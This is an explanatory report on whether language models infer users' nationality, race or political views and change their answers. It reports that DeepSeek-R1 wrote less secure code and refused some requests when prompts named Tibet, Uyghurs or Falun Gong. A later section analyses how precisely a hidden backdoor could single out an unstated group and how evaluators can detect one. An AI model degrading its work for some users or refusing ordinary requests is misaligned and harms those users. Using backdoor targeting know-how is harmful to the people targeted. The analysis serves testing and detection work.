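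ChatGPT's memory has changed since it wrote these notes. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes a newer system that combines details from many past conversations in the background. In one example, a user asks for takeout that is still open tonight without saying where they are. ChatGPT suggests restaurants near Portola Valley, California, when it uses the newer memory, but places in Singapore when it uses an outdated memory of a trip. The Singapore guess would be wrong even though the user had said they were there.

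Models can also store their own bad guesses. In *The Personalization Mirage*, Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026) gave 12 models three facts about each of 150 invented users and asked for things such as a birthday gift suggestion or a description of the user's apartment. Another model judged that 35% to 49% of what they wrote about the users went beyond the evidence. That is much worse than ChatGPT's real notes, but describing an apartment from three facts practically requires making things up. The rate ranged from 27% to 59% across the tasks.

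In a small follow-up with two invented users, the models kept a profile over eight rounds of conversation. The five that added guesses fastest removed at most 5% of their earlier ones, while two others discarded most of theirs. The models had instructions to preserve what they had recorded, so this is weak evidence about ordinary use. Still, if a model mistook a Nigerian programmer for an American in the first week, the error could stay in its notes.

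An open-weight model on someone's own computer has no memory of this kind unless other software, such as Mem0 or MemGPT, supplies it. These programs maintain a profile of the user and add relevant parts of it to the prompt. A person who installed one would give a downloaded model some of the same clues that ChatGPT collects, and the model wouldn't have to infer their country again in every conversation.

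## Does a model act on an identity that it can infer?

Models often fail to use a nationality that they can infer. In a 2026 test, they almost always identified the user's country after two small cues, but they often answered in units of measurement that people there don't use. Names, political views and conversation topics also change a model's answers, though the effect depends heavily on the cue and the question. The best-known case of a model writing worse code for particular groups comes from prompts that named those groups, so it is weak evidence about users who don't say which group they belong to.

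### Guessing and adapting

Most studies of attribute inference measure inference on request, in which someone asks a model to name a user's group. In unprompted adaptation, the model changes its answer to suit an identity that it presumes without being asked to infer one. If a researcher shows a model Nisha's message about her hydro bill and asks where she lives, the model may well answer Canada. When Nisha sends the message herself, the same model might explain either Canadian or American tax rules.

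A model can also adapt its answer without guessing anything about the user. The word "hydro" often appears in text about Canadian household bills, and that association alone could lead a model to apply Canadian rules. A changed answer is therefore weak evidence that the model has identified the user's group.

### Two cues and a thermometer

Miao, Zhu and Shwartz (2026), in *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding*, used the same conversations to test whether models infer a user's cultural context and whether they apply it in their responses. Their dataset, CAPRI, has 4,992 short dialogues in English, each about one of 172 images. The users come from Brazil, China, France, India, Iran, Israel, Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

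In one dialogue, a user contacts customer support about a thermometer marked in both Fahrenheit and Celsius. He gives his name as Antoine and his phone number in the French format, then asks what the temperature is. The right answer is in Celsius for Antoine and in Fahrenheit for an American user named James. In other dialogues, the user asks about distance, speed, room size or price. Each country has standard units for these, so the researchers could mark the answers right or wrong.

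Each dialogue had several versions, with no cues, one cue, two cues or the statement "I am from France". Without cues, the models almost never named the right country. One cue raised their accuracy to about 80%, and two made it nearly perfect. Accuracy on units started at 30–60% but rose much more slowly and fell well behind accuracy on countries. When the user stated their country, the gap narrowed for every model except Llama 3.2 11B.

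People did better with the same cues. The researchers recruited people who had lived in the relevant country for at least five years and had them take the chatbot's role. Excluding those who hadn't followed the task, participants chose the right units 91% of the time.

Accuracy on units is an imperfect measure of adaptation, because eight of the ten countries use metric units throughout. Based on the dataset's counts, a program that always answered in metric units and US dollars would be right for about 74% of the dialogues.

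The test prompt also told the models to customize their answers to the user's "preference and cultural background", though it didn't tell them to work out what that background was. Without this instruction, a model might adapt even less.

Reasoning removed most of the gap between naming a user's country and choosing the right units. Models chose the right units more often when they reasoned before answering, and even more often when the prompt told them to infer the user's background first. With that instruction, the best models were at least as accurate on units as on naming the country. A model can name the wrong country and still choose the right units, since Brazil and France, for example, both use Celsius. Small models still had trouble. The largest version of Google's Gemma 4 explicitly connected the user's background to its choice of unit in 93% of its reasoning texts, compared with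 3% for the smallest.

The models therefore had the information they needed but often didn't use it until a reasoning step made it explicit. Many current models reason by default, so they probably adapt more than the direct answers suggest. Nobody had trained these models to react to a user's country, and deliberate training could make them use this information more often.

Writing in another language reduced the problem but didn't solve it. The researchers translated the price dialogues into Korean, French and Portuguese and gave them to Qwen3-VL 32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. The model easily named the country from the language alone, but it still gave prices in US dollars 29% of the time when there were no other cues and 5% of the time when there were two.

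Some of the questions had no right answer, such as whether a clock shows afternoon or evening. Compared with a neutral dialogue, adding two cues changed 6% to 9% of the answers from the three models examined. Many of these changes were not specific to one country. For one clock image, a single cue changed Gemini's answer from "evening" to "night" for nine of the ten countries.

### Names and political views

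Names have a clearer effect on answers to questions about culture. In *Presumed Cultural Identity*, Pawar, Arora and colleagues (2025) put "My name is [name]" before questions about food, clothing, rituals and traditions, using 30 common first names from each of 30 countries. Another model judged whether each answer favored a particular country. The researchers took how often answers favored that country when the prompt included a name and subtracted how often they did when it included none.

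With Llama 3.1 8B, Korean names raised the share of answers favoring Korea by about 40 to 50 percentage points, and Russian names did the same for Russia. Indian names had a strong effect across models. Irish, Brazilian and Filipino names had little effect, and with some models they made suggestions from those countries slightly less common.

When several countries shared a name, the models usually favored one of the larger ones. About 10% of answers to someone named Mark favored the United States, 6% the United Kingdom, 3% Ireland and 1% Canada. Models made the same kind of mistake when guessing nationality from full names. Only a small number of the names in the study led to many culture-specific answers.

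These questions invite the model to think about culture. The effect was especially strong for questions containing the word "tradition", which is rare in practical requests such as fixing a spreadsheet. If Nisha asked what to cook for a family celebration, the model might well suggest Indian recipes because of her name, but it is much less clear that her name would change a formula for adding up invoices.

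Political views can also affect later answers. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025), in *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, gave ChatGPT-4o four opinions typical of either Republicans or Democrats, on guns, abortion, vaccination and diversity programs. They never named a party. They supplied the opinions through either custom instructions, which users write to tell ChatGPT about themselves, or the memory feature. Then they asked eight questions in new chats.

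The news stories and scientific developments that ChatGPT chose showed no political pattern. Its answers about how to improve America differed more. With Republican opinions in the custom instructions, ChatGPT suggested securing the border, supporting local school choice and enforcing term limits. With Democratic ones, it suggested clean energy, automatic voter registration and more equal school funding. Its descriptions of the effects of climate change were much the same for everyone.

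This evidence is suggestive but limited, because the researchers asked most questions only once for each version, so some of the differences could be random. They also measured the word overlap between answers on a scale from 0 to 1. Answers from the two Republican versions, one using memory and the other custom instructions, had an average overlap of 0.23, which was no higher than the 0.24 or 0.25 between Republican and Democratic answers.

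Giving four opinions on partisan issues also comes close to stating a party, and custom instructions exist so that users can ask for tailored answers. The researchers found it harder to get opinions into ChatGPT's memory. It stored nothing when they repeated their statements up to ten times, and saved some opinions only after long discussions or a direct request to remember them.

### Who the user is or what they talked about

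*Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues, 2026) suggests that much of models' apparent adaptation to a user's identity is a reaction to the topic of conversation. The study used more than 34,000 real English conversations between chatbots and people who had reported details such as their age, gender and ethnicity. After each conversation, the researchers added an unrelated question about salary, medical care, legal rights, government benefits or politics, and compared the answers of three open-weight models.

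Some differences between groups were statistically significant, but they were tiny. Where salary recommendations differed significantly, the gap between the two most distinct groups averaged $360 and never exceeded $571. Individual conversations could change a recommendation by as much as $20,000. On the yes-or-no questions, the most distinct groups got different answers to at most about 2.5 questions in 50. Region of birth, region of residence, religion and ethnicity made more difference than education or political leaning.

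The researchers also compared pairs of users. The table shows the average difference between the salaries that Gemma 3 12B recommended to the two users in a pair.

| | Same topic | Different topics |
|---|---|---|
| Same group | $1,494 | $1,678 |
| Different groups | $1,508 | $1,681 |

Changing the topic added about $180, while changing the group added between $3 and $14. Most of the variation remained when both the group and the topic were the same, so other features of the conversations must have mattered too. The 22 topics were broad. In the other collection, which had 560 specific topics, a statistical model using topic and other features accounted for 78% of the variation in Llama's salary recommendations. Conversations about luxury travel led to higher recommendations, and those about budgets or job searches led to lower ones.

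Some of the effects are hard to explain as adaptation to the user. For example, people who had talked about pets were more likely to get advice to see a doctor.

A model can still treat groups differently because they tend to talk about different topics. Younger users talked about job searches more often, which helps explain why the model recommended slightly lower salaries for them. It could do this without inferring their age. But taking topics into account reduced the influence of personal attributes by a median of about 14%, so topics explained only part of the pattern.

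The researchers also asked a stronger model, Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6, to infer seven attributes from single conversations. It beat a baseline of always choosing the most common answer on only two of them, gender and English proficiency. Its F1 score on ethnicity was 68.4 out of 100, compared with 73.2 for the baseline, and its score on religion was 58.8, compared with 59.9.

This result is compatible with the 81% accuracy that Zaman and Garimella found for country. They used people's whole ChatGPT histories, while Kimi was given one conversation at a time and didn't have to name a country. The result suggests that a single conversation often contains too little evidence for a model to act on someone's ethnicity or religion.

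Telling the models to ignore user characteristics had little effect outside politics. That makes sense if they were reacting to topics, since telling a model to ignore a user's age wouldn't stop it from reacting to an earlier discussion of job searches.

### Why cues for the same group disagree

Researchers often use a single cue, such as a name, to test how a model treats a group. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues, 2026) tested whether other cues would lead to the same conclusions. The study signaled a user's gender, race or age through a name, an explicit statement or an earlier conversation, with two versions of each cue. Seven models then answered 1,666 questions, giving more than ten million responses.

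For each cue, the researchers made 24 comparisons between groups, covering eight tasks and three attributes. The groups differed significantly in 20 comparisons when users stated their identity, in nine when the cue was a conversation written by a real person, and in one when it was a name in the system prompt. Whether a study finds that models treat groups differently therefore depends heavily on which cue it tests.

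Which group got which answer also depended on the cue. Real conversations made a difference in nine cases, and another cue produced exactly the same differences between groups in only two of them. On two of the tasks, the pattern for Black and White users reversed when the prompt stated their race instead of supplying an earlier conversation.

One reason is that models recognize some cues much better than others. In *Demographic Probing of Large Language Models Lacks Construct Validity*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B to infer the user's race from prompts with different cues. This is the study with the Cadillac conversation and the user named Tyrone. The table shows the model's recall for Black users.

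| Cue | Black users identified (%) |
|---|---|
| Race stated outright | 99.4 |
| African American English | 14.8 |
| First name, depending on the list | 4.8–11.5 |
| Earlier conversation, depending on the dataset | 0.1–1.7 |

Llama answered "White" for nearly everyone unless the prompt stated their race. Gemini's recall for Black voters in Florida was 82%, but Gemini is a much stronger model, and Dasanaike gave it full names and counties. Tonneau and colleagues gave Llama only a first name, in a note attached to a question about something else. That is closer to how names appear in chatbot conversations, although a stronger model would probably do better.

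Cues also carry information unrelated to the group. Adding an earlier conversation raised the prompt's reading level by about five school grades, while rewriting the prompt in African American English lowered it by about two thirds of a grade. Reading level affected the models' advice independently of race. A difference in advice between two cues may therefore come from long words or complex sentences rather than from anything the model inferred about the person.

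Tonneau and colleagues also found that the type of cue mattered more than the user's race. The shifts in the models' answers for Black and White users had a correlation of about 0.98 when the type of cue was the same. For users of the same race with different types of cue, the correlation was 0.66.

Weeber and colleagues report much higher correlations between cues, from 0.91 to 0.96, probably because they compared the answers themselves rather than the shifts. A model recommends a higher salary for a surgeon than for a cashier whatever name comes before the question, so the answers correlate strongly even if the cues affect them differently.

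Some evidence suggests that models act on identities they have inferred. In the study by Tonneau and colleagues, the race a model guessed predicted its advice better than the race the cue was supposed to signal. This correlation doesn't show that the guess influenced the advice, because a feature of the text could affect both. But if models do act on their guesses, that would help explain why a name has so little effect when the model doesn't associate it with a group.

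A test that uses one cue can miss a behavior that depends on another cue. For example, models showed dialect prejudice by judging speakers of African American English harshly, but they described African Americans favorably when the prompt named the group.

### Code for Tibet

The behavior with the most obvious security consequences is writing worse code for some users. CrowdStrike tested DeepSeek-R1 for this by adding a few words to a system prompt that described the model as a helpful assistant that generates code. The additions described who the code was for, such as "a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan", and none was relevant to the task. CrowdStrike ran 50 programming tasks in ten areas of security with 121 versions of the prompt, repeating each combination five times.

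Another model scored each program's vulnerability from 1 to 5. To check the scores, a person rated 85 of the programs, and the model agreed with that person 91% of the time on which were vulnerable. CrowdStrike downloaded DeepSeek-R1 and ran it directly, so no filter in DeepSeek's app could have caused the results.

The share of vulnerable programs rose from 19% when nothing was added to the prompt to 27.2% when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. References to Uyghurs and Falun Gong also made the code significantly less secure. In a separate experiment, DeepSeek-R1 built a website for a Uyghur community that did not check who was logged in, so anyone could open the administrator's page. The company repeated the request several times and found severe flaws every time. Websites for a football fan club had less serious flaws.

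The increase for Tibet may be due to chance. The model wrote 250 programs for each version of the prompt, so 27.2% means 68 vulnerable programs, compared with about 48 at the normal rate. Among 120 altered prompts, one or two would probably show an increase this large by chance, and CrowdStrike does not describe a correction for so many comparisons. Chance is a poorer explanation for the whole pattern, because the groups associated with worse code were ones that the Chinese government considers sensitive.

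DeepSeek-R1 also refused to write code for Falun Gong 45% of the time. In some of these cases, it planned the program in detail in its reasoning, then refused in one line. The refusals must have come from the model, since there was no outside filter.

CrowdStrike's preferred explanation is emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one thing changes its behavior in unrelated areas. Chinese rules require AI services to follow "core socialist values", and training DeepSeek-R1 to comply may have taught it to associate words such as "Uyghurs" with negative qualities. That association may then have affected its code. CrowdStrike had too little information about the training to test this explanation.

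A smaller model trained on DeepSeek-R1's responses showed much the same pattern, often more extreme. This somewhat supports the result, but the two models aren't independent. Booz Allen and Luria also found that other Chinese models wrote weaker code, but they tested code for American government and defense customers rather than for Tibetans or Uyghurs, so their results don't replicate CrowdStrike's.

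### Code for Brazilians, Indians and Spaniards

In September 2026, Gupta, Figueiredo and colleagues reported in *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get* that they found no systematic differences in the security of code written for different users. They described users as junior or senior developers who were Brazilian, Indian or Spanish and who were men, women or non-binary people, for a total of 18 personas. Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B then solved 1,055 programming puzzles for each persona and for a user with no description.

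The models' responses clearly reflected the descriptions. About two thirds of Gemini's responses included a greeting such as "Hola", "Olá" or "Namaste", and a third contained longer text in the persona's language. The researchers tried five ways of presenting the description and chose the one that produced the most references to the persona, so these rates are probably higher than in ordinary use.

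The personas had a small, inconsistent effect on whether the code worked. Gemini solved 67.6% of the puzzles for the user with no description and an average of 66.0% for the personas. Its drop was statistically significant only for the junior non-binary Indian developer, for whom it solved 64.0%. GPT-OSS-120B scored 3.4 to 5.7 points higher with every persona than with no description, but about a fifth of its responses were missing, mostly on hard puzzles.

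Gemini's code also scored lower on a standard maintainability index. The score fell from 75.6 with no description to 65.8 for a junior Spanish woman, and the drop was generally larger for junior developers than for senior ones. The paper's abstract describes the effects on maintainability as negligible, but its detailed results classify some as large. Some of the drop may be an artifact, because comments in another language can add lines and lower the score.

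The security result doesn't contradict CrowdStrike's. Programming puzzles mostly require calculation and rarely involve passwords, databases or websites, so a model has few chances to write the kinds of flaws CrowdStrike looked for. Brazil, India and Spain are also poor substitutes for Tibet in a test of political training, and neither model was Chinese.

Both studies stated the context outright, so neither tested indirect cues. CrowdStrike's prompts also described the organization that the code was for, not the user. A Tibetan programmer who asked DeepSeek-R1 for a payment page without mentioning Tibet would have been in the baseline group, as would a Brazilian who asked Gemini for help without mentioning Brazil. To treat either of them differently because of their nationality or ethnicity, a model would have to infer it from other clues and then act on the guess. The models in CAPRI often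 failed to act on what they had inferred.

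## How precisely could a hidden behavior single out a group that does not identify itself?

A hidden behavior that relied on a model's guesses about nationality would miss many of its targets. If the group made up one user in a thousand, the behavior would probably affect more outsiders than members. These estimates come from whole chat histories, which contain far more evidence than a single conversation. A behavior that required stronger evidence would affect fewer outsiders but miss even more of the group. Training could improve on the published accuracy figures, but it can't distinguish members from outsiders who write the same things.

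### From error rates to precision

Suppose *N* people use a model and a share *b* of them, the base rate, belong to the targeted group. The behavior reaches *N* × *b* × recall of the members. It also affects *N* × (1 − *b*) × false positive rate of the outsiders by mistake. Precision is the first number divided by the sum of the two, and *N* cancels out:

precision = recall × base rate / (recall × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate))

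This assumes the model acts on every guess. If it acted on a random half of its guesses, it would affect half as many members and half as many outsiders, so precision would stay the same.

Zaman and Garimella's study of donated ChatGPT histories reports recall and precision for each country, from which one can calculate the false positive rates. Their model correctly identified 101 of the 190 Pakistanis. Since its precision was 0.98, it must have labeled about 103 donors as Pakistani, including about two of the 867 donors from other countries. The last two columns of the table apply the formula to groups that make up 1% and 0.1% of users.

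| Country | Recall (%) | False positives | False positive rate (%) | Precision at 1% of users (%) | Precision at 0.1% of users (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 81 | 3 of 852 | 0.35 | 70 | 19 |
| India | 95 | 59 of 601 | 9.8 | 9 | 1 |
| Nigeria | 75 | 2 of 851 | 0.24 | 76 | 24 |
| Pakistan | 53 | 2 of 867 | 0.23 | 70 | 19 |

(The false positives add up to 66, which is also the number of donors whom the model placed in the wrong one of the four countries.)

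India has the highest recall and by far the lowest precision, because the model answered "India" for so many people from elsewhere. For a rare group, the false positive rate matters more than recall. If 10,000 of a million users were Pakistani, the model would correctly identify about 5,300 of them and mislabel about 2,300 others as Pakistani. If only 1,000 were Pakistani, it would correctly identify about 530 and still mislabel about 2,300 others.

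Members outnumber outsiders among the people affected only if the false positive rate is below roughly recall × base rate. With the recall for Pakistan and a base rate of 0.1%, the model would have to mislabel fewer than one in about 1,900 outsiders. The study had only 867 outsiders for Pakistan, too few to measure a rate that low.

These precision estimates also rest on only two false positives. A 95% confidence interval for Pakistan's false positive rate runs from about 0.03% to 0.83%, so precision could be anywhere from 39% to 95% at a base rate of 1%, and from 6% to 66% at 0.1%.

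The mix of countries in the sample is a bigger problem, and it probably makes the figures for India look worse than they should. Most of the people the model mistook for Indians seem to have been Pakistani. If all 59 were, it mistook 31% of the Pakistanis for Indians and none of the Brazilians or Nigerians. Suppose that 10% of a chatbot's users were Indian and 1% were Pakistani. If the model made this mistake only with Pakistanis, and at that 31% rate, its precision for India would be 97%. Applying the 9.8% rate to all non-Indian users would give 52%. Pakistan's figures may be too favorable, because the sample left out many of the people who are easiest to confuse with Pakistanis.

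### Sparing outsiders means missing members

A model that acts only on strong evidence makes fewer mistakes but reaches fewer people. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) measured this tradeoff in *Conf-Profile* on 1,000 users of the Chinese video platform Douyin. They trained a small open-weight model to infer six attributes, such as occupation and education, from users' profiles and from keywords about the videos they watched, searched for or posted. The model rated its confidence in each guess from 1 to 5, and the researchers discarded guesses rated below a chosen level.

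| Lowest confidence accepted | Precision (%) | Recall (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64.8 | 84.5 |
| 2 | 66.3 | 75.1 |
| 3 | 69.4 | 61.8 |
| 4 | 72.0 | 45.5 |
| 5 | 77.1 | 30.4 |

At the strictest level, precision was 12 points higher but recall was almost two thirds lower. The tradeoff was more extreme for Kurnaz and Hale's classifier of British voters, which made no mistakes at its strictest setting but classified only 3% of people.

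Neither study covered nationality, where the tradeoff could be better or worse depending on how many members of a nationality give a clue that outsiders almost never give. Many Nigerians mention naira, for example, but a Nigerian who only asks about Python gives no such clue.

The smaller the group, the harder it is for a hidden behavior to reach most members without also reaching many outsiders. A hypothetical group of 1,000 people among a million users shows this, using invented error rates. A behavior with a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 2% would reach 800 members and about 20,000 outsiders. Stricter criteria that cut recall to 10% and the false positive rate to 0.01% would reach 100 members and about as many outsiders, and would miss the other 900 members.

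The hidden behavior would mostly reach members who write openly about their country, language or religion. Low recall therefore does little to protect these members, even if it protects most of the group.

### Does confidence track accuracy?

A model can hold back when its guess is likely to be wrong only if it is more confident in its correct guesses than in its wrong ones. In Lee and colleagues' study of political alignment, GPT-4o's confidence was a good guide to its accuracy. For non-political arguments on Debate.org, results were best using only the roughly 30% of texts about which the model was most confident.

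*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, an October 2026 case study, found the opposite for GPT-4o. It asked six models to match three short exam answers about happiness to writers aged 17, 28 and 45. GPT-4o tended to be more confident when it was wrong (a correlation of −0.27 between confidence and correctness), as did Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Confidence had no detectable relationship with correctness for GPT-5.6 Sol or DeepSeek V4, and only a weak positive one for Claude Fable 5. With no context in the prompt, DeepSeek V4 reported an average confidence of 88% but matched only 23% of the answers correctly, compared with 33% for random matching.

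The choice of texts probably explains much of the difference. The 17-year-old had written the most formal answer and the 45-year-old had written about hockey tickets, so the usual stereotypes were misleading. Three texts can't show how common such cases are, but they suggest that a model's confidence is least reliable for people whose writing doesn't fit the stereotypes. A Nigerian programmer whose fluent English leads a model to answer "American" may be another example.

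A model's stated probabilities can be too high or too low even when its more confident guesses are more accurate. Dasanaike found that GPT-4o's probabilities on Florida voters' names differed from its actual accuracy by 16 percentage points on average, mostly because it was overconfident, compared with 10 points for BISG, the method based on census tables. When Desai and colleagues asked Claude models to name authors, the models were underconfident.

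A probability from a balanced test also overstates the chance that someone is a member when the group is rare. Suppose half of the people in a test are members, and the guesses a model makes with 90% confidence are correct 90% of the time. Evidence that makes the model 90% confident someone is a member is nine times as common among members as among outsiders. If only 1% of users are members, the same evidence gives odds of 9 × 1/99, or a probability of about 8%.

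Training can also make a model's confidence less informative. Li and colleagues rewarded a model partly according to its stated confidence, and it learned to be confident about almost everything. Accepting only its most confident guesses then raised precision by less than one point.

### Is measured accuracy a ceiling?

Most studies only prompt a model for a guess, but training can often make guesses from the same text more accurate, as it did when Gemma 7B was trained to identify essay writers' first languages. Dasanaike fine-tuned a tiny open-weight model, Qwen3-0.6B, on about 1,200 names labeled by Gemini, and its accuracy on American racial categories rose from 7.3% to 75.7%. Part of that gain must have come from learning to give a valid answer, because the original score was well below random guessing. The trained model was still less accurate than Gemini, which scored 83.3%.

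Li and colleagues used labels from DeepSeek-R1 in training the much smaller Qwen3-8B, whose average F1 rose from 59 to 73, above DeepSeek-R1's 68. The gains came from attributes such as occupation, which rose from 51 to 70, while scores for age and gender, which users could list in their profiles, barely changed. *UserGPT Technical Report* (2026) also found that a model trained to profile users beat leading models that were only prompted.

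A poor score from a prompted model is therefore weak evidence that a model trained for the task would also do poorly. This matters for backdoors because whoever plants one controls the training.

The firm limit is the overlap between what members and outsiders write. If an Indian and a Pakistani both ask, in the same words, how to sort a list in Python, no model can tell them apart from that question. For any text, the best possible guess depends on the base rate and on one ratio:

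P(text | member) / P(text | outsider)

Training can help a model estimate this ratio but can't change the ratio itself. Suppose 40% of a group's members write only things that outsiders write just as often. A behavior that reached those members would also affect the outsiders who wrote the same things, and if the group is rare, these outsiders would far outnumber those members.

Language models seem to be close to the limit of what American names reveal about race, since the best models do only a little better than BISG with full names. Dasanaike attributes errors on names that several groups share to "a limit on the information" that a name carries. But newer models are still improving quickly at identifying individual authors.

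Looking inside a model doesn't remove the limit either. Researchers sometimes train a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations instead of its answers. In earlier work, probes on Llama 2 13B predicted users' age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from conversations, with scores between 0.91 and 0.98. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) found that a classifier using only the words of those conversations did almost as well, so the probes' scores can't establish that Llama had inferred these traits.

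Those conversations were also artificially easy to classify, because GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 had written them while playing users with assigned attributes. The word-based classifier's score fell to between 0.76 and 0.90 when it was trained on GPT-3.5's conversations and tested on Llama's, because it had partly learned how GPT-3.5 writes. Neplenbroek and colleagues found that, on real conversations, probes generally beat simple baselines only in some of the models' later layers.

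The limit on precision depends on the input, so more text can raise it. For example, a chatbot with a stored note that a user lives in Lahore can distinguish that user from someone else who asks the same question.

### Why a second cue may add little

Several weak cues can add up to strong evidence, but only if each one adds new information. An Australian who writes "colour" is also likely to write "fortnight", so seeing both words is only slightly stronger evidence that a writer is British than seeing one.

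Suppose a group makes up 1% of users, and that half of its members and 5% of outsiders use a certain word. A model that labeled everyone who used the word a member would have a precision of 9%. A second word is equally common in both groups:

- If the two words are unrelated within each group, 25% of members and 0.25% of outsiders use both. Precision rises to 50%.
- If 80% of the members who use the first word also use the second, and 40% of such outsiders do, then 40% of members and 2% of outsiders use both. Precision rises only to 17%.

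Multiplying the strength of the two cues would give an estimate of 50% in either case. The names study has a real example of overlapping evidence, since knowing the county helped Gemini much less once it had the full name.

BISG multiplies its evidence in this way, although surnames and places are often related within a racial group. To isolate the resulting error, Greengard and Gelman (*An improved BISG for inferring race from surname and geolocation*, 2023) gave BISG exact figures for Florida's registered voters and tested it on the same voters. It still underestimated the number of Hispanic voters in 88% of counties, and in nearly half of all counties its estimate was at least 25% too low.

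Multiplying the evidence from a surname and a location can therefore understate their combined evidence as well as overstate it. Greengard and Gelman note that Korean surnames are common in Fort Lee, New Jersey, so someone named Kim there is more likely to be Asian than BISG's formula suggests. In a separate test, adding data on which surnames occur in which counties reduced their average error in Florida from 10% to 4%. Chasalow and colleagues found that their version of BISG was less precise for most groups where names and places were more closely related.

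### When the prompt states an affiliation

A behavior that responds to a stated identity avoids most of these problems. In *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025), probes learned to tell from users' introductions which group they belonged to, or that they hadn't said, with up to 100% accuracy. But such a behavior misses everyone who doesn't state their identity. It can also affect the wrong people, such as a lawyer who pastes in a letter that states a client's identity.

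*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (September 2026) tested a model whose hidden political slant depended partly on a claim to work for the federal government. The researchers tried to find such behaviors without knowing what they were. They trained a clean model to imitate the suspect model's internal activations on ordinary prompts, then looked for other prompts on which the two models still differed.

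The method detected all eight backdoored models in the study, but the one with the federal condition stood out least. On prompts that met its condition, the difference was about 7 standard deviations above normal, compared with 8 to 205 for the others. Prompts that nearly met the condition also stood out, at almost 4 standard deviations, so an investigator can notice something odd about a subject without finding the exact condition.

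The researchers tested only models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and warn that a clean result doesn't prove a model is safe. They also didn't test a condition that depended on inferring an unstated nationality or ethnicity.

### What this means for testing

Evaluators often look for unequal treatment by changing a name, a dialect or a few details and comparing the answers. If a hidden behavior depends on the model recognizing the group, imperfect recognition makes the difference look smaller:

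measured gap = full effect × (share of cued prompts that activate it − share of comparison prompts that activate it)

A hypothetical backdoor might raise the share of vulnerable programs by 8.2 points from a baseline of 19%, the same increase CrowdStrike found for Tibet. The table shows roughly how many programs an evaluator would need from each version of the prompt to have an 80% chance of detecting that gap at the 5% significance level. These numbers apply only if the comparison prompts never activate the behavior.

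| Cued prompts on which the model recognizes the group (%) | Measured gap (points) | Programs needed per version |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8.2 | 410 |
| 53, as for Pakistanis' chat histories | 4.3 | 1,400 |
| 14.8, as for Llama 3.1 8B with African American English | 1.2 | 17,000 |

A test that relied on names or dialect could easily miss a real backdoor, even if it were as large as CrowdStrike's, with 250 programs per version.

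Evaluators can ask a model to name the group to check whether it recognizes their cues, though a model with a backdoor might recognize more than it reports. Testing only with users who state their identity isn't enough. *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (2026) found that probes trained on explicit statements about users did not recover what models inferred from natural conversations. Real writing by members of the group is a better test than a standard prompt with a new name at the top, especially if it includes long conversations and people who don't fit the stereotype.

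Misfires can also expose a backdoor during ordinary testing, but they may be rare. At Pakistan's false positive rate of 0.23%, testers from other groups would need about 1,300 independent tests for a 95% chance of triggering the behavior at least once, and they would then have to notice it. A strange political statement might stand out, but an added security flaw would not, because the code is already vulnerable 19% of the time.

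The measured effect also depends on the comparison group. Suppose a backdoor targeted Indians and the model recognized 95% of them but also mistook 31% of Pakistanis for Indians. Comparing Indians with Pakistanis would show 64% of the full effect. Comparing them with Brazilians, whom the model rarely or never mistook for Indians, would show about 95%. Evaluators need both comparisons, because the one with Pakistanis would show who else the backdoor affects.
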